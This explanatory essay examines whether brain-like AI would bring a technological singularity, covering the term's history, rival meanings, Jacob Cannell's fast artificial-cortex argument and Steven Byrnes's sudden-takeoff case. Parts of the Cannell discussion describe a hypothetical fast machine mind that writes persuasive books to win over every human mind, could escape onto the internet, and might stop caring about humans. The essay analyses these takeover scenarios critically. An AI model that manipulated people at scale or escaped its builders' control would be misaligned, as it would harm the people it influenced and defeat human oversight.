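# Would brain-like AI bring about a technological singularity? The argument, the rival accounts and the record of predictions

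## What "singularity" and "brain-like AI" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast or so deeply that people can no longer use earlier trends to predict what follows. Writers disagree about what would cause it. Some focus on the human brain, especially the cortex, the folded outer sheet that handles most perception, language and reasoning. They argue that if engineers could build a machine that works like the cortex, a singularity would follow, and people could foresee it.

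Supporters and critics of that claim often argue about different things, because "singularity", "brain-like" and "predictable" all have several meanings. They also often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is a system that can learn and do nearly any intellectual task a person can, though writers disagree about how capable it must be. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

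### Where the word came from

The first known use of "singularity" about technology is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician, who died in 1957, by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it takes every value, with at most one exception, in any neighbourhood of the point, however small. Ulam did not explain how far he meant the comparison to go.

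It is unclear whether von Neumann or Ulam made the comparison. Ulam put von Neumann's preceding remark in quotation marks but not this one, so the word "singularity" may be Ulam's own. EBSCO's *Technological singularity* nevertheless attributes the term to von Neumann and dates his use of it to 1958, the year after he died. Ulam's sentence is about the pace of change in general and doesn't mention computers.

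In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines that outdo their makers, but he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the two ideas together in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He quoted Ulam and Good, remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, and made the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without that, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil tied the singularity to long-run growth curves and predicted dates for it.

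### Three senses of "singularity"

By the late 2000s, "singularity" had so many meanings that some critics wanted to drop the word. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature and sorted most of the discussion into accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already made the same division in a blog post (Yudkowsky, 2007). He called the three groups schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

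| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make a future different in kind | Only an equally smart mind could foresee what they would do, so the future beyond them is wholly unpredictable | Vinge |
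| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design minds that are smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, and the ascent runs quickly to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

Kurzweil bases his version of accelerating change on his "law of accelerating returns". In Sandberg's summary, each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better methods for producing the next, so progress grows exponentially. Success then attracts more resources, and the growth rate also rises. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually stops yielding improvements, and Kurzweil expects a new one to replace it. He applies the law to biological evolution as well as technology, so on his account AI is one product of a long-running acceleration.

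An exponential curve, oddly enough, has no singularity in it. Sandberg discusses a simple equation for the growth of knowledge that makes this visible:

X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

X is the stock of knowledge, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the production of more. Take X = 1 at the start and g = 0.01 per year. If φ = 1, growth is exponential, and knowledge grows about 2.7-fold in a century with no year that stands out. If φ = 2, the formula reaches infinity in year 100. Growth like this, whose rate rises with size so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, is called hyperbolic. Few if any writers expect infinite progress. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has misled people into dismissing the subject as unphysical, when such a formula might fit growth well for a time and then stop applying. Someone who assumes exponential growth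 instead has to date the singularity by choosing a threshold, such as a computer as powerful as a brain, and finding the year in which the curve crosses it.

The horizon sense concerns what people can know. For Vinge the singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and the closest comparison he found was the rise of humans among the animals. He reported that science-fiction writers, who try to extrapolate for a living, were already finding a point beyond which they could not see the future. A singularity in this sense does not require a machine that resembles a brain. Artificial intelligence was only one of the four routes Vinge listed. Large computer networks might also "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain itself.

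In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) later explained why he had borrowed the term. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, whether or not anything becomes infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before. "Less knowable" is much weaker than the strong claim in the table. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue: anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level. But a weak player who can't predict the moves can still predict that Deep Blue will win, and the strong claim rules out such coarser predictions.

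An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems improve it faster. Good expected one because designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would also be better at designing machines. Yudkowsky compares the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better AI software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs better chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

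In Yudkowsky's view, the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. This forecaster accepts the strong form of accelerating change but rejects the strong form of the horizon, since 2099 lies beyond it. The forecaster must also reject the strong form of the intelligence explosion, because progress should outpace Moore's law once machines that think at the speed of transistors do the research.

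Someone can also expect Vinge's horizon without believing in accelerating change. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence rises at a steady rate while human intelligence stays the same. Observers barely notice the machines while they are far below the human range, and are then surprised when the machines pass through it.

These differences affect how to read current announcements. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity" and described the transition as one exponential with no decisive tipping point. His statement is at least coherent if "singularity" means accelerating change. It is hard to reconcile with a horizon beyond which existing models fail, and it does not by itself mean that AI systems have begun to improve AI in a runaway loop.

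### Three things people call brain-like

The idea of a singularity has been tied to the brain from the start. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He believed the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". That phrase doesn't specify how closely the circuitry should follow the brain, and people now use "brain-like" for three quite different things.

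A whole brain emulation is a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. If it worked, the copy would have that person's memories and skills and would start at human level. Its makers could in principle succeed without understanding how the brain produces thought, provided they recorded its parts and connections accurately enough. The simplest way to go beyond human level is to run the emulation faster, which Vinge calls "weak superhumanity". He doubts that speed alone would achieve much, and asks whether a dog's mind, run for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. Copying may matter more than speed. Sandberg concludes from growth models that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if mental capital can be copied, through AI or brain emulation.

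A second project is to reproduce how the cortex learns without copying what any particular cortex has learned. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on this possibility, describes it in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* as AGI built on "similar principles of learning and cognition as the human brain". Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that, in his picture, the brain has a learning subsystem, mainly the cortex and hippocampus, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that sets the goals and reward signals. Byrnes locates the steering subsystem around the hypothalamus and brainstem. Such a machine would start without any person's memories and have to learn about the world for itself, and its programmers would have to decide what it finds rewarding.

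How hard this would be depends on facts about the cortex that neuroscientists still dispute. The hypothesis of cortical uniformity is that all regions of the cortex run much the same learning algorithm on different inputs. Byrnes adds the related hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch, so it contains no useful knowledge at first. In a survey of opinion that he admits is a caricature, he says Randall O'Reilly, Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George would probably agree with most or all of this. He says evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would strongly disagree, because they think evolution has equipped the cortex with specialised modules. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, one learning algorithm will not be enough, and engineers will also have to find or replace the inborn structure.

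In its loosest sense, "brain-like" covers all artificial neural networks. These networks consist of many simple units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a result, and training adjusts the weights. Neurons inspired the idea, but the training procedure need not resemble anything that happens in a brain. A more useful definition of brain-like AI is AI that uses the learning principles of the human brain, especially those of the cortex, whether or not it copies a particular brain. Emulations and cortex-style learners both meet this definition, but an artificial neural network meets it only if it learns by those principles.

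Large language models, the basis of today's leading AI systems, are artificial neural networks. Developers first train them to predict text, then refine them with further training. Byrnes denies that they are brain-like in the stricter sense. He thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that no one has yet invented in software. A model-based reinforcement learning system builds a model of the world, uses it to work out what its actions would lead to, and learns from rewards which results to pursue. In his view, language models instead get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, since training turns observed text directly into a disposition to produce similar text. He considers this unlike anything in biology, including human social imitation. He also points out that humans invented language from nothing, and says language models could not do so without language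 in their training data.

Whether this settles the question depends on which principles one counts. In Byrnes's account, the cortex builds its model of the world by predicting sensory input, and the first stage of language-model training also consists of prediction. People who consider prediction central to cortical learning therefore have some reason to call language models brain-like, while those who emphasise reward, planning and continual learning have reason not to. Byrnes's "overwhelmingly" is also a judgement about proportions, which change as developers add more reward-based training on top of text prediction. If language models count as brain-like, their progress already provides direct evidence on whether brain-like AI leads to a singularity; otherwise, it is only indirect evidence about a machine that nobody has built.

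### What "a predictable consequence" could mean

Someone who calls a singularity a predictable consequence of brain-like AI may only be making a conditional forecast that a singularity will follow if engineers build such AI. A dated forecast adds a year, which requires a further claim about how fast the engineers will succeed. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make separate claims that people may well build human-level AI before 2100 and that an intelligence explosion is likely if they do. They base neither claim on Moore's law.

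Vinge combined the two in the opening lines of his essay. He first made a dated forecast, that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He then added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended", a claim about what that intelligence would lead to. Later he wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of the day could be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, and the singularity might never come. That possibility casts doubt on his date, but not on his claim about what would happen if somebody built the machine.

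The two forecasts can differ widely. Suppose a person is 90% confident that brain-like AI would lead to a singularity, but sees only a 10% chance that anyone will build it by 2040. The chance of a singularity from brain-like AI built by then is 9%. Byrnes has detailed views about what brain-like AGI would be like, but when pressed for a date, he offers 5 to 25 years and allows that it might be more or less.

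The conditional claim also depends on what sort of AI engineers build. Muehlhauser cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed in 2010 that AI leads to an intelligence explosion if people build it by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm that its designers understand would be a more natural candidate than a copied brain, because engineers could copy a brain without knowing how to make it more intelligent.

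People who agree that brain-like AI would bring a singularity, and even agree on the decade, can still disagree about how it would unfold. The period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it is called takeoff. Vinge contrasted a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no agreed beginning or end, with a hard takeoff, which comes without obvious warning and is over in perhaps less than 100 hours. Writers draw the line in different places; here "sudden" means up to about two years and "gradual" means longer. Sandberg also asks whether the change would be local, with one system or small group pulling far ahead, or global, with the whole economy speeding up together.

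A singularity in Vinge's sense is a point beyond which events can't be predicted. A forecaster can still predict without contradiction that this point will come, and even roughly when, as long as the forecast doesn't extend past it.

A dated forecast is wrong if its year passes without the predicted event, but a conditional forecast can't be tested directly until the machine exists. Missed dates therefore don't refute a conditional forecast, and continued improvement in computers alone doesn't support it.

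## The argument that an artificial cortex leads to a singularity

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the online forum LessWrong, has argued that engineers could rebuild the cortex in electronics and that the resulting mind would think far faster than any person. He described such a mind in a 2011 essay. Four years later, in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015), he argued that the brain is a general-purpose learner and therefore a natural model for AGI. Neither text contains a complete argument for a singularity, but together they supply most of the steps:

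1. The cortex runs a general learning algorithm, and people acquire most of their adult abilities through it.
2. Engineers can build electronic circuits that run the same algorithm.
3. Electronic parts switch about a million times faster than neurons, so a mind built from them could think about a million times faster than a person.
4. Whoever has built one such mind can copy it.
5. Many fast minds would do research and produce culture at a pace that people could neither follow nor control.
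6. An artificial cortex therefore leads, inevitably, to a singularity.

"Singularity" here has Vinge's sense of a horizon, and the argument needs neither Kurzweil's growth curves nor machines that redesign themselves.

### How much Cannell claims

The numbering and the last step are a reconstruction, and Cannell doesn't claim in either text that a singularity is inevitable. He presented the 2011 essay as speculation about what engineers could build, and what the machine could do, if researchers fully understood the brain's circuits and had a large budget. The essay covers the steps about electronics and speed and the cultural half of step 5, but Cannell expected the machine to do little research because the computers it used would be too slow for it.

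The claim about learning comes from *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. It mentions copying only in passing, as part of one way to train a superhuman driver, which is to put learners in a realistic simulator and copy the best. Cannell concludes that brain-like AGI "could be surprisingly close, and may appear suddenly". That claim concerns when AGI arrives and does not specify how long takeoff would last.

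Cannell's article uses the phrase "continuous recursive self-improvement" differently from other writers, who use it for AI that designs better AI. He applies it to a universal learning machine, which he defines by its initial assumptions about the world, its initial goals and its learning algorithm. He means that the machine keeps revising its own program, including the parts that do the revising. On his account every human brain already does this, and no human brain has rapidly become superintelligent as a result. He also sides with the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued against Yudkowsky that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to accumulated knowledge and computing power, with new architectures adding little.

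Cannell came closest to making the whole argument, combining speed, copying and research, in a separate online discussion. He suspected that by about 2020 chipmakers would find it much harder to shrink circuits, but that human-level AI would emerge anyway. He also suspected that a growing population of fast artificial minds would then develop the next generation of technology, which would be beyond human understanding.

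### A cortex is only part of the design

Cannell's universal learning hypothesis goes further than cortical uniformity. He holds that the genome supplies the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that people learn everything else. Experiments in which ferrets' auditory cortex learned to process signals from the eyes support the hypothesis's claim about the cortex, though critics interpret them differently. His most extreme claim is that culture accounts for 99.999% of the adult mind, measured as information. The argument does not depend on this figure. If evolution had built in a tenth of the mind, engineers would have more to reproduce, but a general learner could still acquire the rest.

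The larger difficulty is that, by Cannell's own account, an "artificial cortex" would also need a controller, a memory and a reward system. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* divides the brain into six main subsystems and compares the cortex to a bank of general-purpose coprocessors. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select actions and route information between cortical regions, much as a central processor would. The hippocampus stores memories of scenes, and the amygdala and related reward circuits estimate how good or bad things are. Evolution has to supply a first version of those estimates, because a newborn can't learn what is good for it without some initial reward. A cortex alone would presumably learn to model its input but have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

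### From a fast neuron to a working mind

Cannell's hardware proposal followed from his view that intelligence is mostly a problem of memory. A person who reads an odd sentence matches each part of it against a store of roughly 10^14 bits in about a second, which is enough time for only a few dozen neural steps. A conventional computer has to move data between its separate memory and processor, so it can consult only a small fraction of its memory at each step. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, both stores data and computes. Cannell wanted to replace synapses with memristors, electronic components that also do both, and he reported that HP expected to have them on the market in 2013.

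He estimated that the brain has 10^14 synapses, so the machine would need about 10^14 memristors. He equated these with a couple of hundred terabytes of memory, or about two bytes per synapse. He expected memristors to compete with flash memory, and the price of flash to fall to about $1 per gigabyte within a few years. At that price, 200 terabytes would cost $200,000.

The $200,000 covers only the memory and excludes the cost of developing the design. Cannell thought a complete machine running at gigahertz speed might cost millions of dollars and draw a megawatt of power. In the discussion under the essay, he estimated that developing AGI would cost $1 billion to $100 billion over 5 to 20 years.

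Several commenters thought that the discovery was the real problem. One objected that Cannell had jumped from a fast neuron to a cortex, then to a particular person's cortex, and then to that person's mind, without estimating how hard any of these steps would be. Cannell's design didn't require the last two steps. He invited readers to imagine waking up as the machine, but he was proposing a new mind that would grow up in a simulated childhood, not a copy of a particular person. He still needed to address the step from neurons to a functioning cortex.

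He answered that neuroscientists already knew roughly what the cortex computes. He described it as hierarchical Bayesian inference, in which the brain uses evidence to update its beliefs at several levels, from small details up to whole objects. He pointed to models of the visual cortex by Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT, which he considered nearly complete in their main computations. He thought the main gaps concerned how cortical regions connect to each other and to deeper structures, and that engineers would not need to fill all of them.

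Cannell's later article, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, weakens this reply. In it he describes HMAX, a vision model by Poggio and colleagues from the late 1990s, as a product of the opposing view, in which evolution builds complex features into the brain. He also concedes that neuroscientists had reached little consensus on how the brain does the work of backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting the weights in an artificial neural network. So by his own account, the cortex's learning rule, which engineers would have to copy for the argument to work, was still an open question four years after he had called the cortical circuit well understood.

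Another commenter doubted that engineers could tell which details of a neuron matter. A processor's designers needed simple, predictable parts, so people who reverse-engineer it can ignore its molecules. Evolution had no such constraint, so a neuron's computation might depend on almost anything in the cell. Cannell replied that researchers would simulate the details only until they understood what the circuit does, then build something simpler that does the same. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that a simpler equivalent exists, which the commenter had questioned.

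A commenter also objected to the use of memristors. A synapse starts out attached at one end and grows towards a partner, and where it connects is part of what the brain computes. A fixed component does not reproduce that process. Cannell answered that memristors were not essential, because what matters is how the circuit is organised, and ordinary circuit elements could do the job with perhaps a tenth of the performance. The commenter reasonably asked why he had then given memristors so much prominence.

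### The million-fold speed-up

The figure of a million comes from dividing the speed of electronic circuits, about a billion cycles per second, by the speed of neurons, whose chemical reactions take around a millisecond and so allow about a thousand steps per second. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind that thinks a million times faster would live through a subjective year in about 32 seconds. An upbringing of 30 years would take it just under 16 minutes.

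The figure is realistic for individual components. Researchers at MIT have built programmable resistors, which serve as synapses in experimental chips, and Adam Zewe of the MIT News Office writes that they run at about a million times the speed of synapses in the human brain. But faster synapses would not guarantee a faster mind, because much else would have to speed up with them, as Cannell's own explanations show.

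When asked why engineers couldn't get the same result from graphics processors (GPUs), the highly parallel chips that now run most AI, he replied that a GPU could reach only about one ten-millionth of its memory in each cycle. He estimated that it would take about 100,000 GPUs to hold the brain's 100 terabytes, and that the simulated cortex would run at about human speed. The million-fold advantage therefore depends entirely on chips that combine memory and computation throughout, as the cortex does, though those chips may not need memristors.

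Quartz's *Electronic synapses that can learn signal the coming of the first real artificial brain* shows how poorly conventional computers suit brain simulation. One simulation ran 1,500 times slower than the brain. By some estimates, a full simulation on such computers would need 12 gigawatts of power, while a brain uses about 20 watts.

Wiring also limits how fast an artificial cortex could run. Cannell estimated that about 100 gigabits per second pass between the regions of the brain, so a million-fold speed-up would require about 100 million gigabits per second. He hoped that the optical links then under development at IBM and Intel would eventually carry such traffic. In the comments he wrote, more cautiously, that the best connections available at the time would probably allow a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times, and that the first artificial cortices would run between human speed and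 a few dozen times faster.

The lower figures change the picture considerably:

| Speed relative to a person | A subjective year lasts | A 30-year upbringing takes | A 1 GHz computer seems to run at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 12 days | 1 year | 33 MHz |
| 100 times | 3.7 days | 3.6 months | 10 MHz |
| 1,000 times | 8.8 hours | 11 days | 1 MHz |
| 1,000,000 times | 32 seconds | 16 minutes | 1 kHz |

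The 16-minute upbringing is also doubtful because Cannell's machine grows up in a virtual world, which would have to run a million times faster than normal too. He admitted that no graphics hardware could render it. At a million times human speed the mind would have only a text terminal, at a thousand times it could have crude video-game scenery, and it could have a richly detailed world only at about human speed. If a human-like mind needs a human-like childhood, as he supposed, the childhood may take years of real time however fast the adult can think. The builders would have to do this only once if they could then copy the result.

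Energy looks like a smaller obstacle. Cannell later argued that the brain, which he then estimated to use 10 watts, is close to the limit of energy efficiency for any ordinary computer. If so, a machine doing the same work a million times faster would draw about 10 megawatts, which is ten times his original guess but within what a large data centre can supply.

### What became of the memristors

HP missed the date Cannell relied on. In September 2015, HP and IBM were still "after" smarter, more efficient memristor chips (Fortune, 2015). The head of Knowm, a smaller company, was promising "a massive leap in efficiency" over the processors then used for AI. Quartz describes Nanobrain, a French laboratory project led by Julie Grollier that was still trying to build working brain-like hardware from memristors.

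Twelve years after the essay, a reader asked Cannell how his expectations had held up. He answered that memristors had been overhyped and crashed, though researchers were still working on them, and that the industry had built huge clusters of GPUs instead. He thought these clusters could not run large brain-like networks at high speed, but could train transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, perhaps 10,000 times faster than human speed. He added that this large speed-up applied only to training transformers, not to running them. He also considered transformers less general because they lack recurrence, the loops through which a network feeds its own activity back into itself.

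The failed forecast is evidence against the essay's dates and prices, but not against the conditional claim. It also shows that the fast hardware the argument depends on was much further from the market than HP's announcement had suggested.

### What a fast mind could do

To a mind that runs a million times faster than a person, everything else would seem a million times slower, including its computers. Cannell calculated that an ordinary workstation would seem to run at about a thousand cycles per second. Compiling a simple program, which takes about half a minute of real time, would take a subjective year. He therefore ruled out chip design and protein folding as ways for the mind to spend its time. The same delay would slow any attempt to rewrite its own software, which partly blocks the obvious route from a fast mind to an intelligence explosion.

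How much a faster mind speeds up a project depends on how much of the project consists of thinking. Computers that seem slow to such a mind still run as fast as they do for a human researcher. If thinking takes up 90% of a project and waiting for computers and experiments takes up the other 10%, a mind that thinks a million times faster finishes the project about ten times faster, because the waiting remains. If thinking is only half of the work, the project goes about twice as fast. These are large gains for a laboratory, but far smaller than a millionfold.

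Commenters suggested that the machine could reduce the waiting by using many workstations at once, doing the work of a large programming team with almost no need for meetings. It could also take over every piece of software that mattered to its work, so that it no longer had to wait for human programmers to reply. Both would help on big projects that divide into separate parts, but wouldn't make a single long computation finish sooner.

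The mind Cannell describes would also be harder to copy than ordinary software, because its speed depends on special hardware. He estimated that if it escaped onto the internet, it would need thousands of GPUs and centuries of subjective effort to produce one poor copy that thought at ordinary human speed. Its builders could copy it more easily by manufacturing more of the chips, and Cannell remarked that anyone who could make one such brain could make two or three. The rate of copying would then depend on factories and money.

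Cannell concluded that the machine's best tool would be writing. If it wrote one book per subjective year, it would finish one every half-minute, or about 2,700 a day. He imagined that some message could win over each human mind, and that a fast enough author could find and write them all. As a precedent, he cited a world religion that began with a single book by an author who thought at ordinary human speed.

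This plan is less practical than he supposed. There were seven billion people in 2011, and a single machine would need 7,000 years to write a book for each of them. Spending an hour of subjective effort per person would reduce that to about ten months, but an hour is not long to work out how to change a stranger's mind. Personal persuasion on that scale would need many copies of the machine, which would again require factories. A single book for everyone would avoid this problem, but people would still read it at human speed, and his own precedent shows that the machine's speed would not be the main advantage.

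Other commenters wondered whether such a mind would stay sane. One second of real time would feel like more than eleven days, so a short conversation would mean years of waiting. Cannell replied that some people choose solitude, that the machine could slow down whenever it wanted to talk, and that several machines could keep each other company. The first commenter answered that minds with such company would have little reason to care about humans. If so, that adds to the worry about control but doesn't make the machine less powerful.

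The builders' aims are a more serious problem for the word "inevitably". As one commenter pointed out, nobody connects 10^14 memristors in imitation of a brain by accident. The builders would know they were trying to create a mind more powerful than their own, and would have plans for it. In Cannell's own scenario, such people raise the machines in a simulation, play many of the characters themselves and keep the machines ignorant of the outside world until they seem ready. Somebody must then decide to run the machines at full speed, manufacture more of them and let them publish. Competition might push people towards those decisions, but that is a claim about companies and governments that facts about the cortex don't establish.

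Twelve years later, Cannell thought he had been right about one thing, that AI's early economic advantage would lie in producing text and perhaps its greatest early risk in its influence on people. He was referring to large language models running on GPUs. Their success supports his guess about writing, but by his own account they are not the artificial cortex on which he had based it.

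## Steven Byrnes: an undiscovered cortical algorithm and a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes has made the most developed current case that brain-like AI would bring a sudden takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025; note added July 2026), he describes a small group that works out how the cortex learns and has a superintelligence within two years. He expects ordinary chips to be enough, whereas Cannell's machine needed special chips to run a million times faster than a person.

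"Foom" is slang for a takeoff so fast that the rest of the world has no time to react. Byrnes knows that few of his colleagues still expect one, and he estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think large language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. The singularity in his argument is closest to Vinge's horizon. He says he plans only as far as brain-like superintelligence, because the machines would be in charge from then on. An intelligence explosion might follow, but his argument doesn't depend on one.

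### From the cortex to superintelligence

Byrnes starts from cortical uniformity, the idea that the whole cortex runs one learning algorithm. He describes the cortex as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. For readers who doubt cortical uniformity, he argues from the whole brain instead. The instructions for building a brain must fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and computers, none of which has much to do with life on the savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" for engineers to find.

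Nobody has found the cortical algorithm yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories that contradict one another about what the cortex's six layers do. Byrnes points out that anyone with a correct and complete theory could turn it into a program that sees, talks and does science, whereas the existing simulations are toy models.

Byrnes thinks language models lack this core, and his test is whether they can run a business. People can think of a company, found it and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from any other kind of mind. He doesn't expect language models ever to do that without human help. He attributes the difference to how people learn. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, without needing a research project first. Researchers who expect AGI to come from language models tend to imagine AI systems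 doing the research that brings AI into each new industry, whereas Byrnes expects one AGI design whose copies learn each job.

He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and could train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. One card might take many months to do this. Byrnes expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, Nvidia chips made for data centres. Each performs about 10^15 operations per second at best, so ten would finish in just over three weeks, close to his estimate of a couple of weeks.

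The guess depends on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. One commenter put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 15 times Byrnes's guess, and the cost at about $200,000. Thousands of companies could afford that, so an error of this size would hardly affect his conclusion. If his guess is 10,000 times too low, only the largest AI companies could train the machine.

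Byrnes says 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive brain-like system from superintelligence. Fifteen people could complete the upper figure in two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

Byrnes counts his 30 person-years to superintelligence from the point when a brain-like system becomes impressive, meaning that it contributes to AI research, opens up a large new market or does other intellectual work that language models can't do. Before that it is an obscure specialty with a few niche uses, and he grants that getting it past this stage takes a great deal of work. As language models improve, a brain-like system has to do more to be impressive, so less work remains between that point and superintelligence. This makes his estimate easier to believe, but it also means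 that the world would already contain very capable language models, which fits less well with his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in a world "not wildly different from today's".

### The AlphaZero analogy

Byrnes explains why the last stretch should be short by comparing brain-like AGI with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. It started with random moves and had no human games to copy. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman after that takes very little more. He expects the same of brain-like AGI, which would also have to reach human understanding on its own.

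Imitating human text was a shortcut that made language models useful early, but Byrnes thinks it also limits them, because it gives them no clear way to go beyond what people already know. People learn from each other differently. A person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means instead of repeating it whenever the same situation comes up. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one of their own. Byrnes infers that any obstacle that could keep a brain-like system from reaching superintelligence would also have kept it from doing useful intellectual work at all.

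Once the system works, its makers could improve it by giving it more neurons, running it faster, making it more curious and less interested in gossip, and copying it so that the copies share what they learn. Byrnes imagines the result as a million fast, telepathic clones of John von Neumann. They might have no idea what cryptocurrency was, for example, but they could study it for a day, which would feel to them like months or years, and then know more about it than any human expert.

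Byrnes puts the gap between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence at zero to two years of calendar time. Zero would mean that a single training run passed both points, perhaps within the same week. A group with a large lead and a well-kept secret could deliberately go slowly, but he thinks this would add months at most. He doesn't expect anyone to sell the system before then, because computing would be cheap enough that the group wouldn't need the revenue, and its engineers would gain more from improving the model than from releasing it.

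None of this requires AI that improves itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's formula divides the effort spent on improving AI by the difficulty of improving it. In these terms, Byrnes predicts a sudden takeoff because the difficulty is low, while *AI 2027* predicts one because effort rises fast. Byrnes agrees that AI systems might speed up the end of the process by doing AI research. But he thinks Yudkowsky has put too much weight on this, because an AI that is already better than people at AI research will be better than them at nearly everything else.

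### When he expects it

Byrnes is much vaguer about the date than about the takeoff. He says "probably 5 to 25 years", which from 2025 means 2030 to 2050, and adds "who knows". He replies to people who find this too soon that language models didn't exist in 2018 but had reached GPT-4 by 2023, and that deep learning as a whole was a backwater as late as 2012. He tells those who find it too late that 2050 is not so far off, and that researchers don't seem to him to be within five years of the answer. In 2026 he repeated the range and again said that the true figure could be lower or higher.

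He doesn't derive these years from a trend or a model. He says his plans would be much the same for 5 years as for 25.

### Objections and his replies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual change, has argued that if a much better kind of AI were possible, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He adds that mathematicians haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and that researchers were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework.

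These cases show that a simple idea can go unnoticed, but nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve suitcases. The cortex is a stronger reply, as Byrnes himself says, because researchers have failed to work out its learning algorithm after decades of well-funded effort. But their failure doesn't show whether the algorithm is simple, because we would also expect them to fail if it were complicated.

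Another objection is that language models will become superintelligent before any rival approach is ready. Byrnes answers that they never will, whatever data, training or tools their developers add. He says that he won't argue for this in the essay and that he could be wrong.

Even if Byrnes is right, the new kind of AI might not differ much from today's. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats AI systems as branches of a family tree, with neural networks from the 1950s near the root and the transformer much further up. It argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, so AGI might branch off from language models quite late. Byrnes accepts that brain-like AGI would be a form of machine learning. But he notes that transformers and the older networks they replaced already follow different curves as computation grows, so the curves for today's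 models needn't apply to their successor.

Language models might discover that successor themselves, which would make it one more product of AI systems doing AI research. Byrnes expects them to help only as earlier research tools such as search engines and software libraries have helped. He also isn't sure it matters who makes the discovery, since the dangerous period begins afterward either way. He may be right about the danger, but it matters more for how sudden the change would be, because a world in which language models can make such discoveries would have changed a great deal before the takeoff he describes.

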